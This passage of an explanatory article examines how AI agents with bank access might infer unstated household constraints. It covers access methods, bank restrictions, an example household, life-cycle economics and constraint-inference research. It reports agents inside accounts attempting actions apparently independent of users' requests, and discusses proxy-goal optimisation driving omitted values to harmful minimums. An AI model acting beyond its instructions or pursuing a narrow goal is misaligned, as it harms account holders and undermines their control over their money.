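# Unstated financial constraints an AI agent must infer before moving a person's money

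## What an AI agent can do with a bank account, and what it is not told

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a person's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, which can explain what a savings account pays, an agent can open the account, move money into it and check the rate the next month. In household finance, the actions that matter are payments and transfers, and in 2026 companies began selling consumers agents that can make them.

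People tend to give an agent short instructions. They don't mention that the rent goes out on Thursday or that the savings are for a car, partly because, until recently, whoever moved the money usually knew what it was for. An unstated constraint is a limit on how money may be moved, which the person relies on but has not told the agent about.

### How an agent reaches an account

The crudest way to give an agent access to a bank account is to share the username and password. The agent opens the bank's website in a browser, logs in, and can then do almost anything the person could do there. This is the usual method, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *Scoop*, and it goes against the guidelines of most banks, which require people to log in to their own accounts. The banks have not vetted the agents either, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

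Some products keep the password away from the AI model. Meta's agent, Muse, can log in without seeing the password, which Meta keeps in secure storage, according to *Introducing Muse* (2026). This protects against password leaks but doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do once it has logged in.

A data connection gives an agent much less access. With the customer's consent, the bank sends account information to an outside company, which can show balances and past transactions but cannot make a payment. Budgeting programs such as Quicken already have this read-only access, and Mills reports that most banks either allow it for agents or are moving toward allowing it.

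Payment permissions give the agent a way to pay but perhaps very little information. Muse can pay at an online checkout through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number and hides the person's real card details. At Meow, a financial technology company, an AI assistant can prepare a bank transfer, but Meow's server stores it as a draft. Whichever assistant created the draft, the money moves only after a person approves it on Meow's dashboard. Mercury, another financial technology company, uses the same pattern for its Command assistant. The model proposes an action, the software enforces the limits and the user authorises the result.

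A mistake has more serious consequences when an agent can transfer money than when it can only read the account. If a read-only agent misjudges when the rent is due, it gives bad advice that the person may still catch, whereas an agent that can transfer money could leave the account short when the rent is due. Both agents see the same balances and transaction history, so the one that can transfer money knows no more about why the money is there.

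### Muse and the banks, September to December 2026

Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026 (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). People message it as they would a friend. It works in its own browser on a machine in Meta's cloud and keeps working after they close the app. Shortly before the launch, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar, reminders* (Gangwar, 2026) said that Muse would be able to track expenses on users' bank accounts. *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (Reuters, 2026) mentions concerns inside Meta that the technology mishandles its access to sensitive personal data.

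A separate program, Sentinel, determines whether an action that Muse proposes goes ahead, stops, or waits for the person's approval. It halts transfers of funds, among other actions, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet. People can also let Muse read without letting it act, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse carries out lower-risk tasks without asking again if the person has already authorised them.

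None of those settings specifies what the money is for. A person could perhaps use them to keep Muse out of a savings account, but only if they anticipated the problem. Meta also says that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, but this helps only with what they have mentioned.

The large American banks reacted within weeks, as Albu (2026) reported on 19 October in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions on its platforms, although customers can still give certain companies read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for a payment an AI authorised, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase cited the risk of "rogue agents" and said it would keep outside agents out until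 its own protective tools were ready.

Three days later, Mills reported that major banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. Some were attempting actions that appeared independent of the user's request, and some had contacted the banks' call centres. The sources are unnamed, and Mills gives no number of accounts, no sum lost and no detailed example of an unwanted transfer. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Mills's sources also said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, which is compatible with the denial because a bank can block agents before it observes any on its platforms.

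According to Mills's report, many banks cannot tell whether the user directed what an agent did. To the bank, an agent that abandoned its instructions would look much like one that guessed wrongly what a vague instruction meant. For example, someone who types "sort out my bills" may get a transfer between two accounts they never mentioned. Some of the October cases may have been wrong guesses of this kind, though the report doesn't show how many.

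The banks' security worry may be sincere, but they also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, and would have it even if agents never made an error. Albu cites a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that AI assistants could move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average American checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

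Little had been settled by early December. On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the regulator's term for AI in general. The framework covers banks' own use of AI, so it doesn't settle whether a customer's agent may log in. It also sets no new expectations for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The framework's approach to classifying risk would carry over well to consumer agents. A bank may classify the risk of a use by its possible consequences, how much agency the machine is given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is.

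Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents' transactions to test consumer protection law. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining banks' liability policies for agents.

### One household and one instruction

In *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?*, The Investor (2026), a pseudonymous blogger on the British site Monevator, imagines the sort of order people will give: "round up all my loose cash from my old bank accounts" and put it somewhere lucrative. The imaginary customer sets one limit, telling the agent to stay away from the betting company Betfair, and only because it had put money there the month before. The example is a joke, but it is believable that a customer would think to state a limit only after the agent had crossed it. There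 is real demand for such a service. The Investor cites an estimate that £327 billion sits in accounts paying less than 1.5%, and guesses that most of it consists of small forgotten sums.

An American household might make a similar request, giving an agent only the instruction "put my spare cash to work". The household has $2,900 in its checking account, and pay of $2,100 is due in ten days. It also has $5,000 in a savings account it has named "car", which earns 4% a year, and it owes $4,200 on a credit card at 22%. The agent can see all of this and can transfer money.

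"Work" could mean earning interest or getting rid of interest the household pays. The textbook-optimal action is the one standard financial theory recommends given only balances, interest rates and stated goals. With savings earning 4% and card debt costing 22%, that action is to pay down the card. This reasoning relies on fungibility, the principle that one dollar is as good as another, wherever people hold it and whatever they call it.

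The household might not treat its dollars as interchangeable. A mental account is a category, such as holiday money or a gift from a grandparent, that affects how a person spends the money in it. An earmark is a purpose that a person gives to a particular sum through a label, a separate account or a habit. An account labeled "Car" looks earmarked, but the label could refer to a car that someone in the household needs by the end of the month to get to work, or to one they bought two years ago without renaming the account afterward. The balance, interest rate and label would be the same in both cases, but the right transfer would be different.

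"Spare" is the harder word, and defining it requires a few terms from economics. Liquidity is how quickly and cheaply a person can turn what they own or can borrow into spendable money. The checking balance is fully liquid, and savings the household can withdraw on demand are nearly so. Unused credit on the card also counts, as long as the card company keeps it available. A liquidity shock is a sudden need for cash or a sudden loss of income or credit, such as when the boiler breaks, an employer cuts shifts or the card company lowers the limit. A buffer is money the household keeps available for such shocks.

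Free cash is the part of a balance that an agent can move without leaving a coming payment short, at a chosen level of confidence. The definition includes a confidence level because nobody knows next week's payments exactly. A household that will tolerate running short one month in twenty has more free cash than one that will tolerate it one month in a hundred, even if their balances and bills are the same. Most of the $2,900 in checking might be free, or none of it, and the agent can't tell from only the balance and the date of the next pay cheque.

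### What the household has left out

The limits that could change the right answer come in several kinds:

- Earmarks: money that the household has set aside for a purpose, such as the car.
- Bill dates: payments that fall due before the next income arrives, including the annual ones that people forget.
- Buffers: cash that stays put in case something goes wrong.
- Legal and contractual rules: a minimum balance, a penalty for early withdrawal, a ceiling on savings for people who receive certain benefits.
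- Other people's claims: a partner's half of a joint account, a flatmate's share of the rent, money held for a parent.

The damage from crossing these limits varies. A limit is hard if crossing it sets off a consequence that the household cannot waive. If the rent payment fails, for example, the landlord may charge a late fee or start to worry about the tenant. A limit is soft if it consists only of the person's own reluctance. Taking money out of the "car" account doesn't make a payment fail, but the household feels exposed or annoyed, or spends an evening trying to put the money back. Soft limits can still matter a lot, because many people would rather pay a late fee than find that software had emptied a fund they had been building for a child.

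Whether a constraint in the list is hard or soft can depend on the circumstances. An earmark becomes hard once the household has promised the money to a dealer for Friday. A buffer is a preference until the boiler breaks and the household needs the money. So an agent that correctly recognises the "car" account as an earmark still doesn't know how bad it would be to touch it. If the agent treated every possible limit as hard, it would move almost nothing, and the card balance would continue to accrue interest at 22%.

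The standard advice to consumers is to set limits themselves. Barrett and Olinger (2026), in *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks*, report experts' warnings that people need safeguards, limits and oversight once agents can move money. This is sensible, but people can only set the limits they think of, and an unstated constraint is often too familiar to come to mind.

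There are three competing views on how an agent should handle constraints the household hasn't stated. The first is that it should put each dollar where it earns or saves the most and leave the household to name any exceptions, which here means paying the card from the car savings. The second is that it should treat the household's existing accounts as instructions, leaving the "car" money alone even if that means paying more interest, and look for spare cash only in checking. The third is that it should ask first and let the household decide.

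Preference elicitation is finding out what a person wants by asking questions or offering choices. Deference is leaving a decision to the person by proposing an action and taking it only if they approve. An agent can do either without the other. It could ask the household ten questions and then move the money without approval, or it could ask nothing and send a finished plan for the household to approve.

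## The case for putting money where it earns or saves most

The view that an agent should put each dollar where it earns or saves the most comes from the life-cycle model, which the economists Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg developed in the 1950s. In this model, a household plans its spending over its whole life, borrowing or saving in some years so that its standard of living varies less than its income.

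### The household's problem

For a household that has savings and also owes money on a card, the problem is to choose spending, savings and debt in every year so as to achieve

$$\max \; E_0 \sum_{t=0}^{T} \beta^t \, u(c_t)$$

subject to the budget constraint

$$S_{t+1} - D_{t+1} = (1+r)S_t - (1+R)D_t + y_t - c_t$$

where neither *S* nor *D* can be negative.

In the first line, *c* is what the household spends in year *t*, and *u* is utility, a measure of how well off that spending leaves it. Utility rises with spending, but an extra $100 adds more in a lean year than in a comfortable one, so the household gains from evening out its spending. The discount factor β, usually a little below one, gives later years less weight. The sum runs from now (year 0) to the end of life (year *T*). The household doesn't know its future income, so it takes the expectation *E*, an average over the possibilities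 given what it knows today. In the budget constraint, *S* is savings, which earn the rate *r*; *D* is card debt, which costs the rate *R*; and *y* is income.

The constraint treats money as fungible because its left-hand side contains only the difference between savings and debt. If a household about to end the year with both uses a dollar of savings to pay down the card, that difference doesn't change. The household can spend the same amount this year and have an extra *R* − *r* dollars next year. When the card rate is above the savings rate, each dollar moved this way leaves the household richer next year whatever happens to its income, so it should keep going until either the savings or the debt runs out.

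Where a household should keep its unspent money depends only on *R* and *r*, which an agent can read off two statements. The agent would have to guess at β, the shape of *u* and forecasts of income only if it were deciding how much the household should spend. So someone who holds this view can concede that the agent knows very little about the person and still want it to pay off the card.

### What the card costs the household

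The household with $4,200 on its card and $5,000 in its "car" account pays $924 a year in interest on the debt at 22%, while the same amount in savings earns $168 at 4%. Repaying the card from savings would therefore gain the household (22% − 4%) × $4,200 = $756 a year, or $63 a month, and leave $800 in the account.

That figure assumes that the card balance would otherwise have stayed at $4,200 all year. A household that would have paid it off after three months anyway would gain only $189. Tax increases the gain, because Americans pay income tax on savings interest and can't deduct card interest. In the 22% tax bracket, the annual gain is about $793.

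The example's card rate is ordinary. US card accounts that incurred interest were charged an average of 22.36% in August 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Credit* (2026). The example's savings rate is generous. The FDIC's *National Rate* (2026) gives a national average of 0.38% for July. If its car fund earned that average, the household would gain about $908 by repaying. Britain has a similar gap. Interest-charging cards cost 21.45% in July (Bank of England, 2026), while money that people can withdraw on demand earned 1.65% in May (Bank of England, *Effective interest rates*, 2026).

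Moving cash between deposit accounts gains much less. If the agent moved $1,000 from checking into savings at 4%, the household would earn $40 in a year, or about $1.10 in the ten days before the next payday.

### What people lose by doing nothing

The model can be useful to an agent because people often don't follow it. The best measurements of this come from mortgages. When interest rates fall, a homeowner with a fixed-rate loan can often save money by refinancing, or replacing the loan with a new one at the lower rate.

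Keys, Pope and Pope (2014), in *Failure to Refinance*, examined about a million US mortgages that were active in December 2010, when the interest rate on new loans was about 4.3%. For 91.4% of borrowers, refinancing would have reduced the remaining interest by more than the fees. That share fell to 41.2% under a formula for optimal refinancing that allows for tax, the chance of moving house and the delay before the savings arrive. The researchers then excluded borrowers who probably couldn't get a new loan because of weak credit, late payments or too little equity in the home. Of those who remained, about 20% were still passing up a refinancing that looked worthwhile and available. Their median loss was $160 a month, or about $11,500 in present value after all the adjustments. Two years later, when rates were even lower, 40% of these households still had the same house and loan.

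The same researchers also studied real offers. In July 2011 a nonprofit lender in Chicago wrote to 446 of its borrowers, all already approved, offering a lower rate with no upfront cost, and 84% did not respond. After a later round of letters, 32 people who hadn't refinanced answered a phone survey. Up to a quarter had not opened the letter. Of those who had, about a third meant to call but never did, and another third thought the savings were too small. Twelve of the 32 said they would be happy for a loan officer to call them. The sample is tiny, but as a group they don't seem to have weighed the offer and preferred the more expensive loan.

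Some borrowers in the national sample may have had a reason for not refinancing that the data missed, such as a lost job. This is much less of a concern in Denmark, where borrowers can refinance without a credit check, even if they owe more than the home is worth, as long as they don't take out extra cash. They can also add the fees to the loan. Andersen, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Inaction in Household Finance*, followed Danish borrowers from 2009 to 2017. About half had still not refinanced four years after it became worthwhile. Missed savings averaged 0.58% of household income a year, and 1.18% among the poorest fifth.

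Their statistical model separates two causes of delay. Wealthy and middle-aged households act as if refinancing is a lot of trouble, so they wait until the saving is large. Older, poorer and less educated households are less likely to consider refinancing at all in a given quarter, however much they would save. An agent could help with both, because software can check rates every day and fill in forms at almost no cost.

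Refinancing is a favourable case for the view, though, because it lowers the monthly payment and, in both Chicago and Denmark, required no upfront cash. Repaying the card from the car fund, by contrast, cuts the household's savings from $5,000 to $800. The mortgage studies are good evidence that people lose money through inattention, but much weaker evidence that people would be better off with less in savings.

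The Harvard economist John Campbell, who worked on the Danish study, has since written a broader account of household financial mistakes with Tarun Ramadorai of Imperial College London. In *Fixed*, Campbell and Ramadorai (2025) sort these mistakes into misjudging a product's benefits, misjudging its costs, failing to shop around and mismanaging the product after buying it. Customers who make mistakes often subsidise better deals for others. For instance, overdraft fees fund free checking accounts, and late fees fund card rewards. Balsinde (2025), summarising a talk by the two economists in *How to Make Personal Finance Work for Everyone*, notes that poorer people earn lower returns on their wealth and pay more on their debt.

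They want more automation, including mortgages that refinance themselves, but they would put automating simple processes ahead of claims to solve complex optimisation problems. They also favour savings accounts that match people's mental accounts, so their views give little support to an agent that empties an account labelled "car".

### How much money is idle

Households show the same inertia with bank deposits, though each has less at stake. Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*, used records of openings and closures for 12 million accounts at 89 US banks and credit unions. They estimate that about 94% of depositors keep their bank in a given year without shopping around. Only 17% of closures involve a customer leaving for better terms, according to the NBER's summary of the paper, *Bank Competition and Inattentive Depositors* (2026). A revised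 version of the paper covers more than 900 banks and finds much the same pattern.

In the model, the average margin that banks take on deposits would fall from 0.68% to 0.32% a year if every depositor were always active. The difference is $18 a year on a $5,000 balance. Depositors become more active when interest rates rise, and research by economists at Wharton and elsewhere, described in Fair Observer, finds that faster payment technology has also made them more alert. Some inaction is therefore probably a sensible response to small stakes, although an agent would make even $18 worth collecting. If everyone's agent collected it, banks would become more fragile. Egan and colleagues estimate that without inactive depositors, the default probabilities of the three largest deposit-taking banks would have risen by more than 20 percentage points during the rate increases of 2022 and 2023.

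The £327 billion that The Investor cites for poorly paid British savings probably comes from a series by Spring, a savings app with an interest in people moving their savings, which analyses data from the firm CACI. In May 2026 Spring put the total in savings accounts earning 1.5% or less at £338 billion, according to Professional Paraplanner's *UK adult savings balances earning 1.5% interest or less exceeds £300 billion* (2026). Accounts with more than £10,000 held £284 billion of it. If this is the same series, The Investor was wrong to guess that most of the money consists of small forgotten sums, and the case for moving it is stronger than the blog post suggested.

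Spring also calculated that British savers lost nearly £10 billion in 2025 (O'Donnell, 2026, *Savings disaster as Britons lose £10BILLION to low-interest accounts*). It counted 6.5 million current accounts (the British term for checking accounts) that held more than £10,000 and paid no interest, with a typical month-end balance of £35,000, and compared them with a savings account paying 4.11%. Multiplying these figures gives about £9.35 billion, so the estimate appears to treat every pound in those accounts as movable. Many British employers pay at the end of the month, shortly before rent and other bills are due, so a month-end balance is a poor guide to what a household can spare.

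The Bank of England has the most reliable total, £283.2 billion in accounts that paid no interest in July 2026. Yurday (2026), in *How much UK cash earns no interest?*, points out that some of this is everyday cash for bills and spending. The total doesn't separate that cash from the rest, but an agent would have to do so for each person before moving their money.

Consultancies have built forecasts on this kind of inertia. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes agents that sweep idle cash into better accounts and bring it back in time for the bills. In *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income*, an opinion piece from Accenture, Abbott warns banks of the same thing. Both pieces state the view without testing it. The customer in McKinsey's example has already stated the constraint by asking the agent to keep $1,000 in checking and to top the account up from savings if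 it falls below $500. McKinsey concedes that an agent might shift funds improperly because it misread what the user wanted.

### Adding real life to the model

The model's defenders point out that it can include any limit the agent knows about, such as rent that is due or a worry about being caught short, which is a good answer to critics who say it ignores real life. If the household wants $1,500 in savings at all times, the agent adds the condition that *S* is at least 1,500 and pays $3,500 off the card instead of $4,200. If the household needs the full $5,000 for a car in March, the agent requires *S* to be at least 5,000 in March. If the household hates to see the car fund shrink, the agent can subtract something from utility for each dollar withdrawn.

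The model then calculates the cost of each limit. Keeping $1,500 in savings costs $126 a year, because it reduces the gain from $756 to $630. Leaving the whole car fund alone costs $63 a month. The household may well decide that the comfort is worth the money, but it wouldn't know how much it was paying without the calculation.

Research on refinancing already handles some limits this way. Andersen and colleagues write a household's incentive to refinance as

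$$I = C - Y - O$$

where *C* is the rate on the old loan, *Y* is the rate on a new one and *O* is a threshold that the saving must exceed before it is worth acting. The threshold rises with the fees, with the chance that the household will soon move, and with the volatility of interest rates, because waiting might bring a better deal. A plan to move house is an unstated constraint, and researchers can't see it in loan records. Keys and colleagues gave every household a 10% chance of moving each year. The Danish study estimated a separate chance for each household that its mortgage would end through a move, a death, a divorce or early repayment. The average was 11.4% and the median 8.1%.

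Defenders of the view also object that a more cautious agent, if it learns what a household wants by watching what it does, may mistake inattention for preference. Such an agent would have concluded that half of those Danish borrowers preferred to pay more for their mortgages. Copying people's habits would preserve their losses, and the Danish losses were largest, relative to income, for the poorest households.

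### What the view assumes about limits nobody has mentioned

To cover limits the agent doesn't know about, this view needs a further assumption, the simplest being that any limit the person hasn't stated doesn't exist. Fintech Takes contrasts an easily followed instruction, to move $500 into checking whenever the balance drops below $100, with one the agent has to interpret, "maximize my bank account's interest income". An agent that took the second instruction literally and assumed there were no unstated limits could empty the checking account the day before the rent was due.

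The American mortgage count suggests how wrong this assumption can be. An adviser who knew only balances, rates and fees would have told 91.4% of borrowers to refinance. For more than half of them, that would have been bad advice at the time, according to a formula that accounted for tax, moving and the value of waiting but not for whether a lender would accept them.

A more careful version treats the unknown limit as a probability, much as the mortgage researchers treated moving. Let *p* be the chance that the household will need the car money within the year, and *L* what it loses if the money has gone. Ignoring any interest saved before the need arises, repaying the card is worth it on average if

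$$(1-p) \times 756 > p \times L$$

If there is a one-in-ten chance that the household will need the money, repaying the card is the better bet unless being without the money would cost more than about $6,800. At even odds, the limit is $756. If the household was going to clear the card after three months anyway, the one-in-ten limit falls to about $1,700. A late fee is far below all of these amounts, but losing a job for lack of a car could easily cost more than any of them.

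The loss would be small if the household could borrow the money back on the card it had just repaid. People who hold this view therefore tend to assume that the card company won't cut the credit limit and that the car dealer takes cards. The agent can calculate the $756 from two statements, but it needs other information for *p* and *L*. The name on the account at least suggests that *p* isn't zero.

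## The case for reading a person's existing accounts as instructions

A household has usually managed its money for years before an agent first logs in. It has decided where its pay goes, when to move money into savings and which balances to leave alone, knowing about the car, the rent and everything else it hasn't told the agent. On this view, the household's existing accounts are evidence of its unstated limits, so the agent leaves money labeled "car" alone unless it has a good reason to move it.

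The argument requires only that a household with a limit tends to have different-looking accounts from a household without one, even if neither is good with money. Most of the research behind this argument comes from robotics, where people also forget to mention what they don't want to happen.

### The vase nobody mentioned

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that a woman called Alice sends to a purple door. The shortest route runs through a vase that Alice forgot to mention, so a robot rewarded only for reaching the door will break it. But Alice has been walking around this room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

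Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), turns this reasoning into a calculation. It starts from a list of features, such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on a carpet, and gives each a weight for how much Alice might like or dislike it. For any set of weights θ, the algorithm works out how Alice would probably have behaved. It assumes that she nearly always picks the better option when the difference is large and picks almost at random when it is small. It then adds up the probability of every past that ends with the room as the robot finds it, *s*₀:

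$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The algorithm looks for the weights that make this probability highest. A penalty on broken vases raises it, because if Alice dislikes broken vases, she will usually leave the vase intact. The weight on carpets hardly affects it, since the room looks the same whether or not she walked on them. The robot adds the inferred weights to its instruction and takes a route to the door that avoids the vase.

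Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in a few small simulated rooms against simpler methods, including one that penalised any change to the room's features. In one room, a toy train ran on batteries, and Alice had already used one of them. The method that penalised change left the remaining battery alone, and the train stopped. RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice was willing to use batteries for this, so its robot delivered the other one. An agent that reads accounts this way can still move money. If a household tops up its checking account from savings every winter when the heating bill arrives, the agent has grounds for doing the same.

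RLSP failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken but directly on the robot's route. The vase had survived because she never went near it, so the algorithm learned nothing about whether she cared, and the robot broke it. (It avoided the vase when the algorithm didn't know where Alice had started, because some of the possible routes then passed the vase.)

For many savings accounts, an untouched balance is very weak evidence that the money is reserved. A household that has always had enough in checking to pay its bills has never had a reason to spend the money it saved for a car. The balance is much stronger evidence if the household has run short of cash and still left it alone.

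The algorithm also needs a model of what would have happened without Alice. The toy train moves along its track by itself, so its position is not evidence of what she wants. Similarly, wages, interest and subscriptions change a bank balance without any new action by the account holder. The $2,900 in the household's checking account may show only that payday was recent.

These rooms were tiny, and the researchers specified their features by hand. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) describe a later version that samples likely pasts instead of adding up all of them. It learned to balance, though not very well, from a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on one leg. They leave open what to do when several people have shaped the same surroundings, as the holders of a joint account have.

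### What happens to the goals nobody lists

A broken vase is a small loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how bad the damage can get when a machine pursues only some of the things a person cares about. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The person is better off with more of each thing they care about, and the machine's goal likewise rises with each thing it mentions.
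- All these things compete for limited resources, so cutting one makes room for more of another.
- Each thing has a minimum level.
- The machine keeps going until its goal is as high as it can get.

The first proof shows that if the process settles, everything the goal leaves out ends at its minimum. Suppose the process settled with some omitted thing above its minimum. The machine could then cut that thing slightly, spend the freed resources on something the goal includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

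The minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem covers cases where it isn't. It applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or unacceptable, which tends to be true when each thing has diminishing returns. (Formally, for any chosen level of utility, the feasible states that give the person at least that much must form a closed and bounded set.) The machine will then eventually push the person's utility below any given level, provided that some unmentioned thing can fall far enough. If nothing stops that thing from falling, the loss has no limit. This holds whichever things the goal omits and whatever method the machine uses to pursue it.

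The damage can come late. In their example, a content recommendation system pursues advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. A bank agent could follow the same path. Moving the household's first $500 of loose cash would probably help, and someone who checked the results then would see nothing wrong. A more capable agent would simply reach the harmful stage sooner, because, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes, a model has no way to distinguish its stand-in goal from the real task.

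The first result applies to banking almost unchanged. It explains why an agent told only to maximise interest income would empty the checking account, and would even overdraw it to the limit if borrowing there were cheap enough. The theorem about unlimited losses fits less well, because the household can't lose more than $5,000 from an account that holds $5,000. The harm from an empty account can be much larger, though, and that harm is *L* in the earlier calculation of whether to repay the card.

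One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to leave everything the goal doesn't mention unchanged. Any gain in the stated goal is then a real gain for the person, since nothing else has changed. They warn that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. An agent can easily leave one bank balance alone, but every transfer lowers some balance, so it couldn't carry out the instruction to "put my spare cash to work" if it left them all alone. It has to work out which balances have limits.

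### Inferring a limit from what people don't do

RLSP needs only a snapshot, but a bank agent can usually see months of transactions as well. It can then compare more directly what the household did with what a household without hidden limits would have done. Scobee and Sastry (2019) developed a method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers someone's goals from their behaviour. Scobee and Sastry's method starts with a known goal and infers the constraint.

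The method gives each possible course of action ξ a probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where *R* is how well it serves the goal. A constraint *C* removes some of these courses. As long as it removes nothing the person actually did, the probability of the *N* courses observed, *D*, is

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in D} e^{R(\xi)}$$

where *Z*(*C*) is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over everything still allowed. The person's behaviour fixes the product on the right. A constraint can therefore make the record more probable only by shrinking *Z*, and it shrinks *Z* most by removing attractive actions that the person never took.

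Suppose that each month a household can pay down its card from the car account, pay it down from checking, or make only the minimum payment. Assume that a household with no hidden limits would choose the car account 70% of the time, checking 20%, and the minimum payment 10%. This household makes the minimum payment. A rule against using the car account excludes the most likely option, which raises the probability of a minimum payment from 10% to 33%. A rule against paying extra from checking would raise it only to 12.5%. The method therefore picks the rule about the car account. Three months of minimum payments are 37 times as probable under that rule as under no rule.

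The method adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit too little. If the threshold for stopping is too low, it infers limits that don't exist, especially with few examples. Scobee and Sastry tested it on 16 volunteers walking around a central obstacle on the floor. From their paths, it correctly inferred the obstacle, but also three constraints that didn't exist. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the goal would have wanted to move that way. As with the faraway vase, people reveal a limit only when they have a reason to cross it.

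The method also requires that the person never broke the rule in the examples. If the household once borrowed $200 from the car account and paid it back, the method has to discard the rule "never touch the car account", even though the repayment is strong evidence that the money has a purpose.

A later method, described in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), finds attractive alternatives by generating behaviour close to an expert's but with a higher score, which it treats as probably forbidden. The algorithm can then learn a rule without anyone breaking it. In simulated robot control, this produced safer behaviour from less data than earlier methods that also learned from fixed records. A bank agent could do something similar, without moving any money, by listing transfers the household didn't make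 that would have left it richer. But the method assumes that the demonstrator did about as well as the hidden limit allowed, which is reasonable for an expert operating a robot but much less so for a family with a savings account.

### When several limits fit the same record

The same behaviour can fit several constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a traveller's detour, which any one of three forbidden areas would explain. Researchers usually choose the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the behaviour, but *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) points out that methods of this kind are designed to reproduce the behaviour, not to find the person's actual constraints.

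Our household has left $5,000 in savings while paying interest on its card. It may be saving for a car, keeping an emergency buffer in an account with an old name, or holding the money for a relative. In all three cases, the money would sit untouched for months. But if the boiler broke, the household would spend an emergency buffer on the repair, might not spend a car fund, and certainly shouldn't spend a relative's money.

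Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, see no clear way to choose between constraints that differ only in situations the person never met, so they propose watching the person do different tasks. Someone who makes toast, washes up and clears the table without ever breaking a plate probably has a rule against breaking plates. For the household, the equivalent tasks would be getting through Christmas, a tax bill and a month of reduced pay. An agent that saw the household manage all three without using the car account would have much better evidence of a rule against using it than an agent that saw only ordinary months.

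Even so, an agent can't identify a constraint exactly in practice. Kim and colleagues derive a condition for doing so that requires as many distinct patterns of expert behaviour as there are combinations of situation and action, with the constraint holding the expert back in every one. They settle for an agent that is at least as safe as the person it learned from. This is a sensible target for money too. If an agent leaves the account alone whenever the household would have, it doesn't need to know whether the money is for a car or a boiler.

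If the examples vary too little, the algorithm may forbid everything the person hasn't done. A bank agent that learned this way would not open a better savings account for a household that had never opened one itself.

Observed behaviour also doesn't show whether a limit is a strict rule or a preference that can be outweighed. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a short route is worth 10 points and a detour 9, yet the traveller always takes the detour. The short route may be forbidden, or the traveller may dislike it by 2 points, which lowers its value to 8. If the detour's value then falls to 7, only the traveller with the dislike switches to the short route.

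The household gives up $63 a month by keeping the car fund instead of using it to repay the card. Even if that choice is deliberate, it shows only that keeping the fund is worth at least $63 a month to the household. If the card's rate rose from 22% to 30%, the cost would be $91 a month, and the record would not show whether the household still thought it worthwhile.

Habits can also outlast the conditions that made them sensible. Suppose the household keeps $1,000 in checking to avoid a failed payment, because a transfer from savings takes two days. An agent that can move money in minutes needs a smaller margin. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that constraint learning doesn't recover the failure the person is trying to avoid, and that what it does recover doesn't transfer easily to a system that behaves differently. *When a Robot is More Capable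 than a Human* (2025) describes a related problem. People who operate a robot through a limiting interface move it slowly and in separate steps, and a robot that imitates them copies the slowness.

### Whether untouched money has a purpose

The main objection to this view is that inertia looks like preference. The Danish borrowers who left their mortgages alone would have seemed to want them that way, and a household that has forgotten its car account will leave it alone at least as reliably as one that is saving for a car.

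The objection seriously weakens the constraint inference described above, because Scobee and Sastry treat each example of behaviour as independent. If the household made only the minimum card payment for 14 months, and the agent counted each month as a separate decision, then under the assumed figures of 70%, 20% and 10%, a rule about the car account would explain the payments about 20 million times as well as no rule. But if the household never thought about the account, all 14 payments result from the same oversight and aren't independent evidence of a rule.

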